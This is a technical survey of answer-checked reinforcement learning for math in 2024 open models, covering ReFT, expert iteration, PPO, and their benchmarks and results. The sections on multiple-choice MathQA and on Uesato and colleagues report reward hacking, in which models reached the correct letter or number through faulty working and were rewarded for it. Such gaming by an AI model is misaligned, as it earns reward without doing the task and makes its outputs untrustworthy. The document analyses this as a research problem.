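# Answer-checked reinforcement learning on mathematics in open models of 2024

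## What is answer-checked reinforcement learning, and what was known before 2024?

Answer-checked reinforcement learning trains a language model on problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. Mathematics suits the method because many problems have a single short answer, often a number, which a few lines of code can check.

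During 2024 several groups applied this method, or close variants, to open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Accuracy rose, mostly modestly, and the models' solutions stayed short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) credits this model with self-verification, reflection and much longer reasoning. Its training also relied on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which raises the question of what had limited the earlier runs.

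### The loop on one problem

*ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical grade-school problem. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting, and she babysat for 50 minutes yesterday. How much did she earn? The answer key gives the number 10.

The model first samples a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling is random, so repeated attempts differ. One attempt might convert 50 minutes into 5/6 of an hour, multiply by 12 and end with "The answer is 10." Another might multiply 12 by 50 and end with 600. A program called the answer check extracts the final number from each attempt and compares it with the answer key. The first attempt receives a reward of 1 and the second receives 0. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. They call the model the policy when they treat it as a distribution over possible responses.

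Training then adjusts the model so that its expected reward *J* goes up. In its simplest form the adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where *R* is the reward of a rollout and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of token *a*ₜ given the question and all the tokens before it. The baseline *b* is the reward to be expected on this question anyway, and the difference *R* − *b* is the advantage. Suppose the model currently solves the babysitting problem one time in four. With a baseline of 0.25, the correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and all its tokens become somewhat more likely. The wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.25, and its tokens become less likely. If the model solves a problem every time, or never, all the advantages are zero and the problem teaches it nothing.

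An outcome reward scores the whole response once, while a process reward scores each step separately. No simple program can decide whether reasoning in ordinary language is valid, so process rewards usually come from human annotators or from a reward model, a network trained to score responses. Reward models can also score whole responses. Their scores are estimates, so a policy under training may drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. An answer check applies a fixed rule instead, but it passes any right answer, even one the model reached by wrong steps.

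The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given solutions token by token. Luong and colleagues point out that a mathematics dataset typically has one written solution per question, so SFT teaches a single path, whereas reinforcement learning can reward any path that ends at the right number. Because a model that almost never produces a correct answer gets almost no reward, many groups first fine-tune on worked solutions, a step known as a warm start, and then apply reinforcement learning. The first rollouts therefore resemble the worked solutions in style and length.

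Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chat assistants, gets its reward from a different source. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on that model's scores. This makes sense for requests that have no answer key, but the babysitting problem has one, so the reward model is optional.

### PPO and the KL penalty

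The best-known algorithm for these updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates a batch of rollouts. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward at every token, and these estimates serve as the baseline. Different steps in one solution can therefore receive different credit. If the value model estimates 0.3 just before the policy converts minutes into hours and 0.8 just after, and the final answer is correct, the conversion receives more credit than the multiplication that follows it.

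PPO then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. The batch was sampled from the policy at the start of the round and becomes a poorer guide as the policy changes, so PPO limits the incentive to change it, which is why the method is called "proximal". Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20 percent in *ReFT*) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

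A separate term, the KL penalty, restrains the policy over the entire run. It subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model with which reinforcement learning began. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty guards against text that scores well but has degenerated in other respects, but it also discourages any new behavior, useful or not.

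### Benchmarks and metrics

Most early work used GSM8K, a set of math word problems that OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

MATH is considerably harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, graded from level 1 to level 5. Each solution puts its final answer inside a box command, so a program can find the answer and compare it with a model's, treating equivalent notations such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems and scored between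 40 and 90 percent. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was among those who scored 90 percent. The best language model in the original experiments scored 6.9 percent.

The third benchmark, AIME, takes its problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that the 2024 and 2025 sets have 30 problems each, with answers of one to three digits. Hendrycks and colleagues place AIME problems at level 5 of their scale. One more correct answer out of 30 raises a score by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in scores mean little.

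Written solutions to these problems are short. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports that reference solutions average 293 characters in GSM8K and 644 in the two hardest levels of MATH. At roughly four characters per token, even the harder set averages well under 200 tokens. Cobbe and colleagues capped their samples at 400 tokens.

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Greedy accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it always chooses the most probable next token. Maj@k is the share it gets right when the most common final answer among *k* sampled solutions counts as its answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports 41 percent greedy accuracy, 47 percent maj@96 and 72 percent pass@96 for a 7-billion-parameter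 Llama 2 model after SFT on GSM8K. The pass@96 figure indicates how many problems the model can sometimes solve, and hence how much reinforcement learning could gain merely by making existing correct solutions more frequent. A user could not obtain that accuracy, because picking out the correct sample requires the answer key.

### Short and long chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Take the question of how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or by 5. A short chain of thought, invented here for illustration, goes straight through:

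> There are 30 two-digit multiples of 3 and 18 of 5. Six are multiples of both. 30 + 18 − 6 = 42.

A long chain of thought might run as follows, usually at far greater length:

> There are 30 two-digit multiples of 3 and 18 of 5, which makes 48. Wait, 15 is in both groups, so I have counted some numbers twice. They are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, so 48 − 6 = 42. Let me check another way. Any 15 consecutive numbers include 7 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 90 two-digit numbers, or 6 such blocks, and 6 × 7 is 42 again.

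*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines a long chain of thought by both unusual length and certain behaviours: exploring several paths, going back when one fails, and finding and correcting errors. Entries in OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of problems with long reasoning, average 5,626 tokens, according to *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026). In one AIME example from *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025), an ordinary instruction-tuned model needed 822 tokens to reach the answer, while a reasoning model used about 1,580 for its first pass and then continued checking.

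The answer check gives both solutions above the same reward of 1. An outcome reward does not directly favour checking and backtracking. Training makes these behaviours more common only if they make correct answers more frequent and the policy already produces them occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. On problems that a model can solve directly, they are unlikely to make correct answers more frequent.

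### Precursors, 2021 to 2022

Cobbe and colleagues showed that a model could learn a lot from labels based only on final answers, though they did not use reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its answer was correct. They then trained a verifier, in effect an early reward model, on these labels. At test time, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 samples per problem, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. They also observed that language models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors.

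Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the answer check to train the model that generates the solutions. Their procedure prompts a model with a few worked examples to attempt every training question, keeps the solutions with correct answers, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats. Where the model fails, a second prompt supplies the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Variants of this loop are called expert iteration, self-training and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues connected the loop to reinforcement learning by noting that, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong solutions contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so discarding them beforehand has nearly the same effect.

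GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 5.8 percent on GSM8K after fine-tuning on final answers alone and 10.7 percent after STaR. Because the baseline was trained without reasoning steps, the comparison does not show that STaR would beat SFT on full solutions. The STaR-trained model usually took as many calculation steps as the human solution, and typically took fewer when the two differed.

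The closest forerunner of the 2024 runs came from DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of reward on GSM8K with one 70-billion-parameter model. All their reinforcement learning was expert iteration, not PPO. In what they call final-answer RL, the model sampled 96 solutions per problem and learned from correct ones. In another version, it learned from the solution scored highest by an outcome-supervised reward model, which was trained on the same right-or-wrong labels. They ran each version from two starting points, the model with a five-example prompt and the model after SFT. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under greedy decoding.

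| Starting point | Before RL | Final-answer RL | RL with outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt | 54.3 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| After SFT | 41.1 | 35.0 | 31.2 |

Rewarding only the final answer cut the prompted model's error by 18 percentage points and the fine-tuned model's by 6, leaving the two close together. Under majority voting, the fine-tuned model's error fell only from 22.3 to 20.2 percent. Fine-tuning on written solutions first therefore left less for reinforcement learning to add. It also did not make the final result much better, even though a written solution supplies hundreds of tokens of supervision per question and a final answer supplies between one and four. Uesato and colleagues picked the best of five training rounds by error on the test set, which makes every trained model in the table look better than it is.

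A learned estimate of correctness worked better as a reward than correctness itself. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-supervised reward model agreed with human judgments of individual steps 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent. They suggested that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the final answer, so the reward model in practice favoured correct solutions with sound reasoning. They warned that this may not hold outside mathematics.

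Checking only the final answer had no such side effect. Uesato and colleagues give an example, chosen as a particularly bad case, in which the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of those from the prompted model after final-answer RL, compared with 11.4 percent for SFT alone. However, the raters often disagreed, and when final-answer RL followed SFT, the rate was 12.1 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase over SFT alone.

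### The runs of 2024

Four projects continued this work before November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 models, but they did not all use the same reward.

- **January 2024, *ReFT* (ByteDance).** An answer check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Where all answers are numbers, a wrong number could earn 0.1.
- **February 2024, DeepSeekMath (DeepSeek).** A reward model trained on answer-checked samples. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of several responses to the same question.
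- **March 2024, Havrilla and colleagues (Meta and others).** An answer check by default. Some experiments instead rewarded steps that matched a reference solution, or used the scores of an outcome reward model.
- **September 2024, Qwen2.5-Math (Alibaba).** A combination of an answer check and a reward model.

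## How did ReFT train on final answers, and what did it gain?

ReFT, short for reinforced fine-tuning, has the simplest reward of the 2024 methods because it relies only on checking the final answer and uses no reward model in training. Luong and colleagues at ByteDance released it in January 2024 and published it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. After a short warm start, ReFT applies reinforcement learning to the questions already used in the warm start, so the second stage requires no new questions or solutions.

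### The warm start

Luong and colleagues used two open Meta models of similar size: CodeLLAMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, and Galactica-6.7B, trained on scientific text. They taught each model to write solutions in a prose format, which explains the working in ordinary sentences, and in a program format, which is a short Python function. For the babysitting problem, the function stores the hourly rate and the minutes worked, divides the minutes by 60, multiplies and returns the result. Scores with programs are much higher because an interpreter runs the function, so the model has to set up the calculation correctly but does no arithmetic itself.

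Luong and colleagues generated the worked solutions by prompting GPT-3.5-turbo with a few examples, which gave them 7,465 GSM8K training questions with prose solutions and 7,356 with programs. On GSM8K the warm start lasted two epochs, or complete passes through the training set, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Some other data required more epochs, such as a version of MathQA with numeric answers, which took ten because its questions are harder and its solutions longer.

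### The reinforcement-learning stage

After the warm start, the policy samples its own solutions. The reward arrives only at the end of a solution and depends on the answer that the check extracts:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is a number, but the wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no answer} \end{cases}$$

An attempt at the babysitting problem that ends with 600 therefore earns 0.1, and one that ends without an answer earns nothing. This partial reward applies only to datasets with numeric answers. Because an attempt can earn it by giving a number, even if the mathematics is wrong, a weak model gets some signal before it solves many problems.

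The KL penalty then takes a charge off the reward at every token:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi^{(0)}(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)$$

Here π^(0) is the initial policy, which serves as the reference model. Luong and colleagues set β to 0.05 for solutions written in prose and 0.01 for solutions written as programs. If the divergences along one solution add up to 10, the total penalty is 0.5 for prose, which is half the reward for a correct answer, and 0.1 for a program.

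Instead of training a second network as PPO's value model, Luong and colleagues attached a single linear layer, called a value head, to the last hidden states of the policy, the internal representation from which it predicts the next token. PPO compares the value head's estimates from one token to the next. If δₜ is the surprise at token *t*, roughly the reward received there plus the change in the estimate, the advantage is

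$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} 0.95^{\,l}\, \delta_{t+l}$$

so a surprise 14 tokens later counts about half as much as an immediate one. This is also how a wrong answer comes to count against the tokens that led to it. Its reward of 0.1 is still positive, but if the value head expected 0.8, the surprise at the end is −0.7.

This stage limited questions to 300 tokens and sampled solutions to 700, which is ample for GSM8K but far too little for a typical long chain of thought. Training ran for 300 epochs at about one thirtieth of the warm start's learning rate. If the policy sampled one solution per question in each epoch, the prose run on GSM8K produced 7,465 × 300 = 2,239,500 rollouts. The warm start had used one written solution for each of the same questions.

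Most of these rollouts probably came from questions that the policy could already solve. In the GSM8K run with programs, the mean reward on the training questions had reached 80 to 90 percent of the maximum by about the 40th epoch. Test accuracy was still rising then, while ordinary SFT had begun to overfit. But a question that the policy always gets right yields an advantage near zero, so fewer and fewer training questions contributed to learning over the remaining 260 epochs.

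### Gains over imitation and self-training

Luong and colleagues compared ReFT with 40 epochs of SFT and with two forms of self-training. For offline self-training, the warm-start model generated 100 solutions to each question. They kept up to ten different correct ones per question and fine-tuned on these together with the original solutions. In online self-training, which is closer to ReFT, the model sampled new solutions at every step and was trained on the correct ones together with the original solutions. It had the same warm start as ReFT and roughly the same settings, but it discarded wrong answers and had no KL penalty.

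The table shows accuracy percentages from an early version of the paper. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and the version of MathQA used here is multiple choice, with five lettered options.

| Model and method | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, programs | SVAMP, prose | SVAMP, programs | MathQA, prose | MathQA, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, SFT | 41.0 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
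| Galactica, offline self-training | 45.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 60.7 | 67.5 |
| Galactica, online self-training | 45.7 | 61.9 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| Galactica, ReFT | 46.8 | 68.4 | 62.3 | 73.9 | 58.3 | 70.4 |
| CodeLLAMA, SFT | 44.0 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 76.2 | 56.5 | 64.2 |
| CodeLLAMA, offline self-training | 38.8 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| CodeLLAMA, online self-training | 40.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 55.5 | 68.2 |
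| CodeLLAMA, ReFT | 53.5 | 72.8 | 60.0 | 78.4 | 57.9 | 71.5 |

ReFT has the best score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but some margins are tiny. On SVAMP, it beats online self-training by three questions in 1,000 for CodeLLAMA in prose and by two for Galactica with programs. Its clearest gains are on GSM8K with programs, where it beats the better self-training method by 6.5 points for Galactica and 7.8 for CodeLLAMA. Its lead for CodeLLAMA on GSM8K in prose is even larger, but part of that lead is due to weak competitors, since both self-training methods did worse there than plain SFT.

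Luong and colleagues later revised their GSM8K scores for CodeLLAMA to 43.59 percent with SFT and 53.30 with ReFT for prose solutions, and to 63.68 and 75.28 for programs. The models they released also make it possible to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the warm start. With programs, they report 63.00 percent for CodeLLAMA after the two warm-start epochs alone. Full SFT added less than a point to this and reinforcement learning added 12.3, so imitating the same solutions for longer would not have produced the gain. Further imitation helped Galactica more. They report that it scored 48.37 percent after the warm start, 58.83 after full SFT and 68.91 after ReFT, so ordinary fine-tuning could have produced about half of its improvement over the warm start.

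Reinforcement learning also helped a far smaller model, the 125-million-parameter version of Galactica. Its accuracy when solving GSM8K problems by writing programs was 23.7 percent with SFT and 29.8 percent with ReFT. The ReFT training took a warm start of ten epochs and then 700 epochs of reinforcement learning.

### Voting and reranking

Luong and colleagues also sampled 100 solutions per test question and chose the final answer either by majority vote or with a reranker, a reward model much like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. The reranker learned from answer-checked samples of the warm-start model and played no part in ReFT's own training. These are the revised accuracies on GSM8K with programs:

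| Choice of answer | CodeLLAMA, SFT | CodeLLAMA, ReFT | Galactica, SFT | Galactica, ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 63.68 | 75.28 | 58.83 | 68.91 |
| Majority of 100 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| Reranker's choice of 100 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 76.4 |

Voting leaves ReFT's lead over SFT almost intact, at 10 points for CodeLLAMA and 9 for Galactica, but reranking cuts it to 4.2 and 3.0. The SFT models with a reranker outperform the ReFT models without one. Much of ReFT's gain in single-solution accuracy therefore came from problems the SFT models could already solve in some of their samples, and a reranker trained on the same answer labels could often pick out a correct one. ReFT's practical advantage is that it needs one sample where the reranker needs 100. The prose results in the early version follow the same pattern, with ReFT leading SFT on CodeLLAMA by 11.3 points with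 voting and 3.8 with reranking.

With its reranker, the CodeLLAMA model scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5-turbo, for which Luong and colleagues cite 78.0 percent using programs. GPT-4 scored 97.0 percent.

### Multiple-choice questions and faulty working

ReFT lost only one comparison, on multiple-choice MathQA with reasoning written in prose, where Galactica scored 0.4 points lower than with SFT. CodeLLAMA gained only 1.4 points there. Luong and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In their example, the problem is to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm, and the options are 277, 266, 198, 288 and 212. The correct answer is half of 18 × 22, which is 198, or option C.

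The sampled solution states the right formula but gives the product as 344 instead of 396. Half of 344 is 172, which is not among the options. The solution still ends with "C", the option for the correct answer of 198, and receives the full reward of 1, so training reinforces the whole solution, including the bad multiplication. If the question had asked for a number, 172 would have been wrong. The choice of C may not have been a blind guess, since 198 is the option closest to 172.

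Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put this problem into a formula. When the reasoning is wrong, they model the probability of still choosing the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the right option in spite of its faulty reasoning, for instance because the other options look implausible. Take pure guessing among five options, which gives a probability of 0.2, and suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right letter. If a model reasons correctly on half of its attempts, it earns a reward on 60 percent of them, and one rewarded solution in six is faulty. If it reasons correctly on only 10 percent, it earns a reward on 28 percent, and nearly two thirds of the rewarded solutions are faulty. The reward is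 least reliable on the hard questions, where the model has most to learn.

To test their explanation, Luong and colleagues used a version of MathQA without options, in which the model must produce the number itself. When the models reasoned in prose, ReFT now beat SFT with both, by 44.9 to 41.1 percent for Galactica and by 41.0 to 36.3 for CodeLLAMA. This fits the explanation, but the numeric version also had fewer training questions (8,955 instead of 14,862) and a longer warm start, so removing the options may not account for the whole change. Luong and colleagues also do not say how often faulty working earned a reward. The program results offer some further support. When the models wrote programs, ReFT gained 5.6 and 7.3 points over SFT on the multiple-choice version, and Luong and colleagues observe that programs are more rigorous, which leaves less room for a mismatch between working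 and answer.

According to Guo and colleagues, the teams that later built Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either dropped multiple-choice questions from their training data or rewrote them to ask for an open answer. Xiaomi's team filtered multiple-choice and proof problems out of MiMo's training data for the same reason (*MiMo*, 2025).

Guo and colleagues think that this throws away useful data. They trained models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers mathematics and many other subjects. They cut each training question to two options, so that a guess succeeds half the time, and tested the models on questions with ten. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87 percent when trained with the wrong option it had been least likely to choose, and 46.98 percent with the one it had been most likely to choose. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 49.36 to 53.22 percent. A plausible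 wrong option can therefore expose faulty reasoning that an implausible one would not.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Luong and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using CodeLLAMA and GSM8K programs. Removing the partial reward of 0.1 made little difference, presumably because the model already returned a number most of the time after the warm start. Accuracy fell from 75.28 to 74.40 percent in the revised results and from 72.7 to 70.9 percent in the early version.

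The KL penalty made far more difference. With β set to 0, the policy collapsed and its accuracy fell to zero. Luong and colleagues concluded that the policy has to explore near the solutions it learned during the warm start. The experiment shows that this run needed a constraint at its learning rate and batch size, but other runs of this kind may not.

A separate value model reached almost the same accuracy as the shared value head, 72.6 against 72.7 percent. The separate model converged in fewer epochs but doubled the computation. The shared head is a disadvantage early in training because its new layer starts from random values and needs several epochs to give useful estimates. Every ReFT run was behind SFT for about the first eight epochs. By the 30th, SFT had levelled off and the ReFT runs were still improving. Luong and colleagues also varied the length of the warm start and found no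 clear advantage for any setting they tried.

None of this training pushed the models towards longer solutions. In one test question, Sam and Harry split 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the task is to find Sam's share. After five epochs, the SFT model's program gave Harry 110 feet, more than the whole fence. The ReFT model's program correctly subtracted 60 from 100 and halved the result. Luong and colleagues remark that ReFT's programs for this question became shorter as they became correct. When they had people rate the quality of solutions, compactness counted in a solution's favour. By that standard, checking a correct result a second time would make a solution worse.

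### Exploration and learning from wrong answers

Luong and colleagues concluded from ReFT's large lead over offline self-training that exploration is essential, meaning that the model must keep sampling new solutions as it improves. Online self-training also explores but discards wrong answers, so they concluded from ReFT's lead over it that wrong answers are essential too.

Their own results support these conclusions only in part. Fresh sampling alone does not seem to be enough, since online and offline self-training score within 1.2 points of each other on GSM8K for both models and in both formats. Learning from wrong answers without fresh sampling does not seem to be enough either. In preliminary experiments, Luong and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method, both of which learn from pairs of better and worse responses. With pairs built from samples of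 the warm-start model, these methods only matched offline self-training. One reason they suggest is that the model produced no wrong solutions to easy questions and no right solutions to hard ones, so those questions yielded no pairs.

The large gain appeared only when the model trained on both fresh samples and wrong answers. But ReFT differs from online self-training in other ways, any of which could account for part of its lead. It has the KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update and a value head that gives different tokens different credit, and it stops imitating the original solutions after the warm start. Havrilla and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration more directly two months later.

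Experiments in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the limit on updates may have been important. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several algorithms and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Training only on correct samples, in a loop much like online self-training, raised accuracy from 23.6 to 52.3 percent, about the same as PPO's 52.5. Adding PPO-style clipping and a correction for samples from a slightly older policy, still without using wrong answers, raised it to 56.1. GRPO, which does learn from wrong answers, reached 56.3. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Xiong and colleagues also found that questions on which every sampled response was wrong could do real harm to training. They suggest that penalizing a response for its wrong final answer is too coarse, since this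 lowers the probability of good and bad steps alike.

They did find that when the policy learned from correct answers alone, its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly, and GRPO overtook the simpler method later in training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct responses and another only on its wrong ones, with a reward of −1. The first copy improved on single attempts, but with more than eight attempts per question it solved fewer problems than the original model. The second came close to PPO and GRPO on single attempts and did better than both with 256 attempts.

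Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training redistributes probability. Lowering a wrong token's probability shifts it to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, whereas raising a correct token's probability takes it from all the alternatives, including those that would have led to other valid solutions. Learning from mistakes therefore works best if the model's next choices are good, as they often are in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extensive mathematical training before any reinforcement learning. The result may not carry over to ReFT, because its base models, CodeLLAMA and Galactica, were much weaker at mathematics.

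## Did reinforcement learning beat simply keeping the correct solutions?

In Luong and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning beat self-training on GSM8K, but the methods differed in too many ways to show why. However, in a broader comparison two months later, Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, did as well as the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO or better in most of their experiments. They concluded that neither method led the models to explore much beyond solutions they could already produce. Later experiments point to weaknesses in PPO itself, and in one recent comparison a policy-gradient method beat filtering for correct solutions by a wide margin.

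### Three algorithms on the same word problems

Havrilla and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on GSM8K and SVAMP. The default reward was the bare answer check.

Each round of expert iteration sampled 96 solutions to every training question at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make sampling less random by favouring the likeliest tokens more strongly. The round then discarded wrong and duplicate solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. The next round sampled from this new model, and the process repeated until accuracy on a validation set stopped rising. Going back to the pretrained model in each round was crucial for the best results.

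PPO sampled far fewer solutions per question. Every round drew 1,024 rollouts at a temperature of 0.7, four for each of 256 questions. PPO trained on these rollouts four times in batches of 256, for 16 gradient steps per round, and the run lasted 4,000 steps. At that rate it would produce about 256,000 rollouts, or 34 per GSM8K training question. To stabilize training, Havrilla and colleagues updated only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the model's fixed weights. They also needed a KL penalty with a β of 0.05, because the policy otherwise collapsed after somewhat more than a hundred updates.

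The third algorithm, return-conditioned training, is meant to learn from mistakes by imitation. Havrilla and colleagues took solutions from their best expert-iteration model and had that model complete each one many times from every intermediate step. They labelled a step "good" if at least half of its completions reached the right answer, and "bad" otherwise. They then trained a new model to write steps that fit a given label, and at test time they always gave it the label "good".

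### Results after a warm start

The table shows percentages on GSM8K for models that began with four epochs of SFT.

| Method | Greedy, 7B | Greedy, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| Return-conditioned training | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |
| PPO, answer check | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| PPO, steps matched to a reference solution | 43 | 50 | 71 | 81 |
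| PPO, reward model on whole solutions | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |
| PPO, reward model on steps | 46 | 51 | 76 | 83 |

Expert iteration gained 7 points over SFT with the smaller model and 5 with the larger, while PPO with the answer check gained 3 with each. But expert iteration took two rounds and about 1.4 million samples to level off, whereas PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000, or eight per question. Both still took around a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling. Expert iteration therefore did better for equal training time, but not for equal numbers of samples.

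More detailed rewards did not help much. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution slightly lowered accuracy, probably because it pushed the models towards the exact solutions in the training set. A reward model raised the 7B model's accuracy under PPO by two points, but it did not help the 13B model or expert iteration. Havrilla and colleagues found that the reward model mainly sped up early learning.

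Return-conditioned training did worse than expert iteration, even though it used samples generated by expert iteration. When Havrilla and colleagues had the model generate its own labels, it often wrote "bad" and then continued with valid steps to the right answer, so it had not learned what the labels meant. In a smaller experiment, they labelled whole solutions instead of steps. The model that generated the data scored 17 percent. A return-conditioned model scored 18 percent when good examples outnumbered bad ones by at least ten to one, but only 15 percent when the two were equal in number.

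### Results without a warm start

Havrilla and colleagues also skipped SFT and began with a prompt with two worked examples. The models' greedy accuracy was very low at first, and both methods raised it a lot.

| Dataset and model | Prompt only | Expert iteration | PPO, answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

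PPO was one point ahead of expert iteration on GSM8K and far behind it on SVAMP. The sampling temperature may have contributed to the SVAMP result. Without a warm start, high temperatures often made PPO collapse, so Havrilla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2. Repeated attempts differ little at that temperature, whereas expert iteration could sample much more widely.

They also cut expert iteration on GSM8K from 96 to four samples per question in each round. It then needed more rounds but used about as many rollouts in total as PPO, which peaked at around 30,000. Its final accuracy was a few points lower than with 96 samples. PPO was already slightly ahead of the 96-sample version, so PPO seems to have learned more from each sample on GSM8K.

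### Deterministic tasks and weak exploration

One reason Havrilla and colleagues gave for why imitating correct solutions could keep up with PPO is that a written solution involves no outside luck. The same tokens always lead to the same final answer, so a solution that earned a reward once would earn it again, and imitating it is fairly safe. In a dice game, a bad move can win by chance, and a method that copies winning games will copy that move too. Earlier theoretical work had found that imitating successful attempts works well in deterministic settings, while PPO tends to do best where outcomes are more random.

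Havrilla and colleagues added that previous studies had found PPO better than filtering when the reward came from a model of human preferences, perhaps because PPO limits how much the policy can change, which keeps it from exploiting that model's mistakes. However, they ran no experiment that varied the randomness of the task. Determinism also cannot be the full explanation, because ReFT beat self-training on the same kind of word problems.

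Their other reason, weak exploration, has more evidence behind it. They argued that the algorithms performed similarly because all of them drew on solutions the models could already produce. To test this, they compared the usual four-epoch warm start with a two-epoch one, using the 7B model on GSM8K.

| Training | Greedy | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 epochs | 36 | 76 |
| SFT, 2 epochs, then PPO | 43 | 80 |
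| SFT, 4 epochs | 41 | 72 |
| SFT, 4 epochs, then PPO | 44 | 77 |

Running SFT for four epochs instead of two raised greedy accuracy but lowered pass@96 and made the model's solutions less varied. Out of 96 attempts at a training question, the two-epoch model produced 3.7 different correct solutions on average and the four-epoch model 2.9. The PPO model's pass@96 was five points higher than the four-epoch model's but only one point higher than the two-epoch model's, so most of PPO's gain recovered what the extra SFT had lost.

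Changes in the solutions during expert iteration support the same conclusion. After four rounds without a warm start, nearly every solution the 13B model wrote was worded differently. But the variety of calculations had peaked after two rounds, so later rounds mostly produced new phrasing for the same arithmetic.

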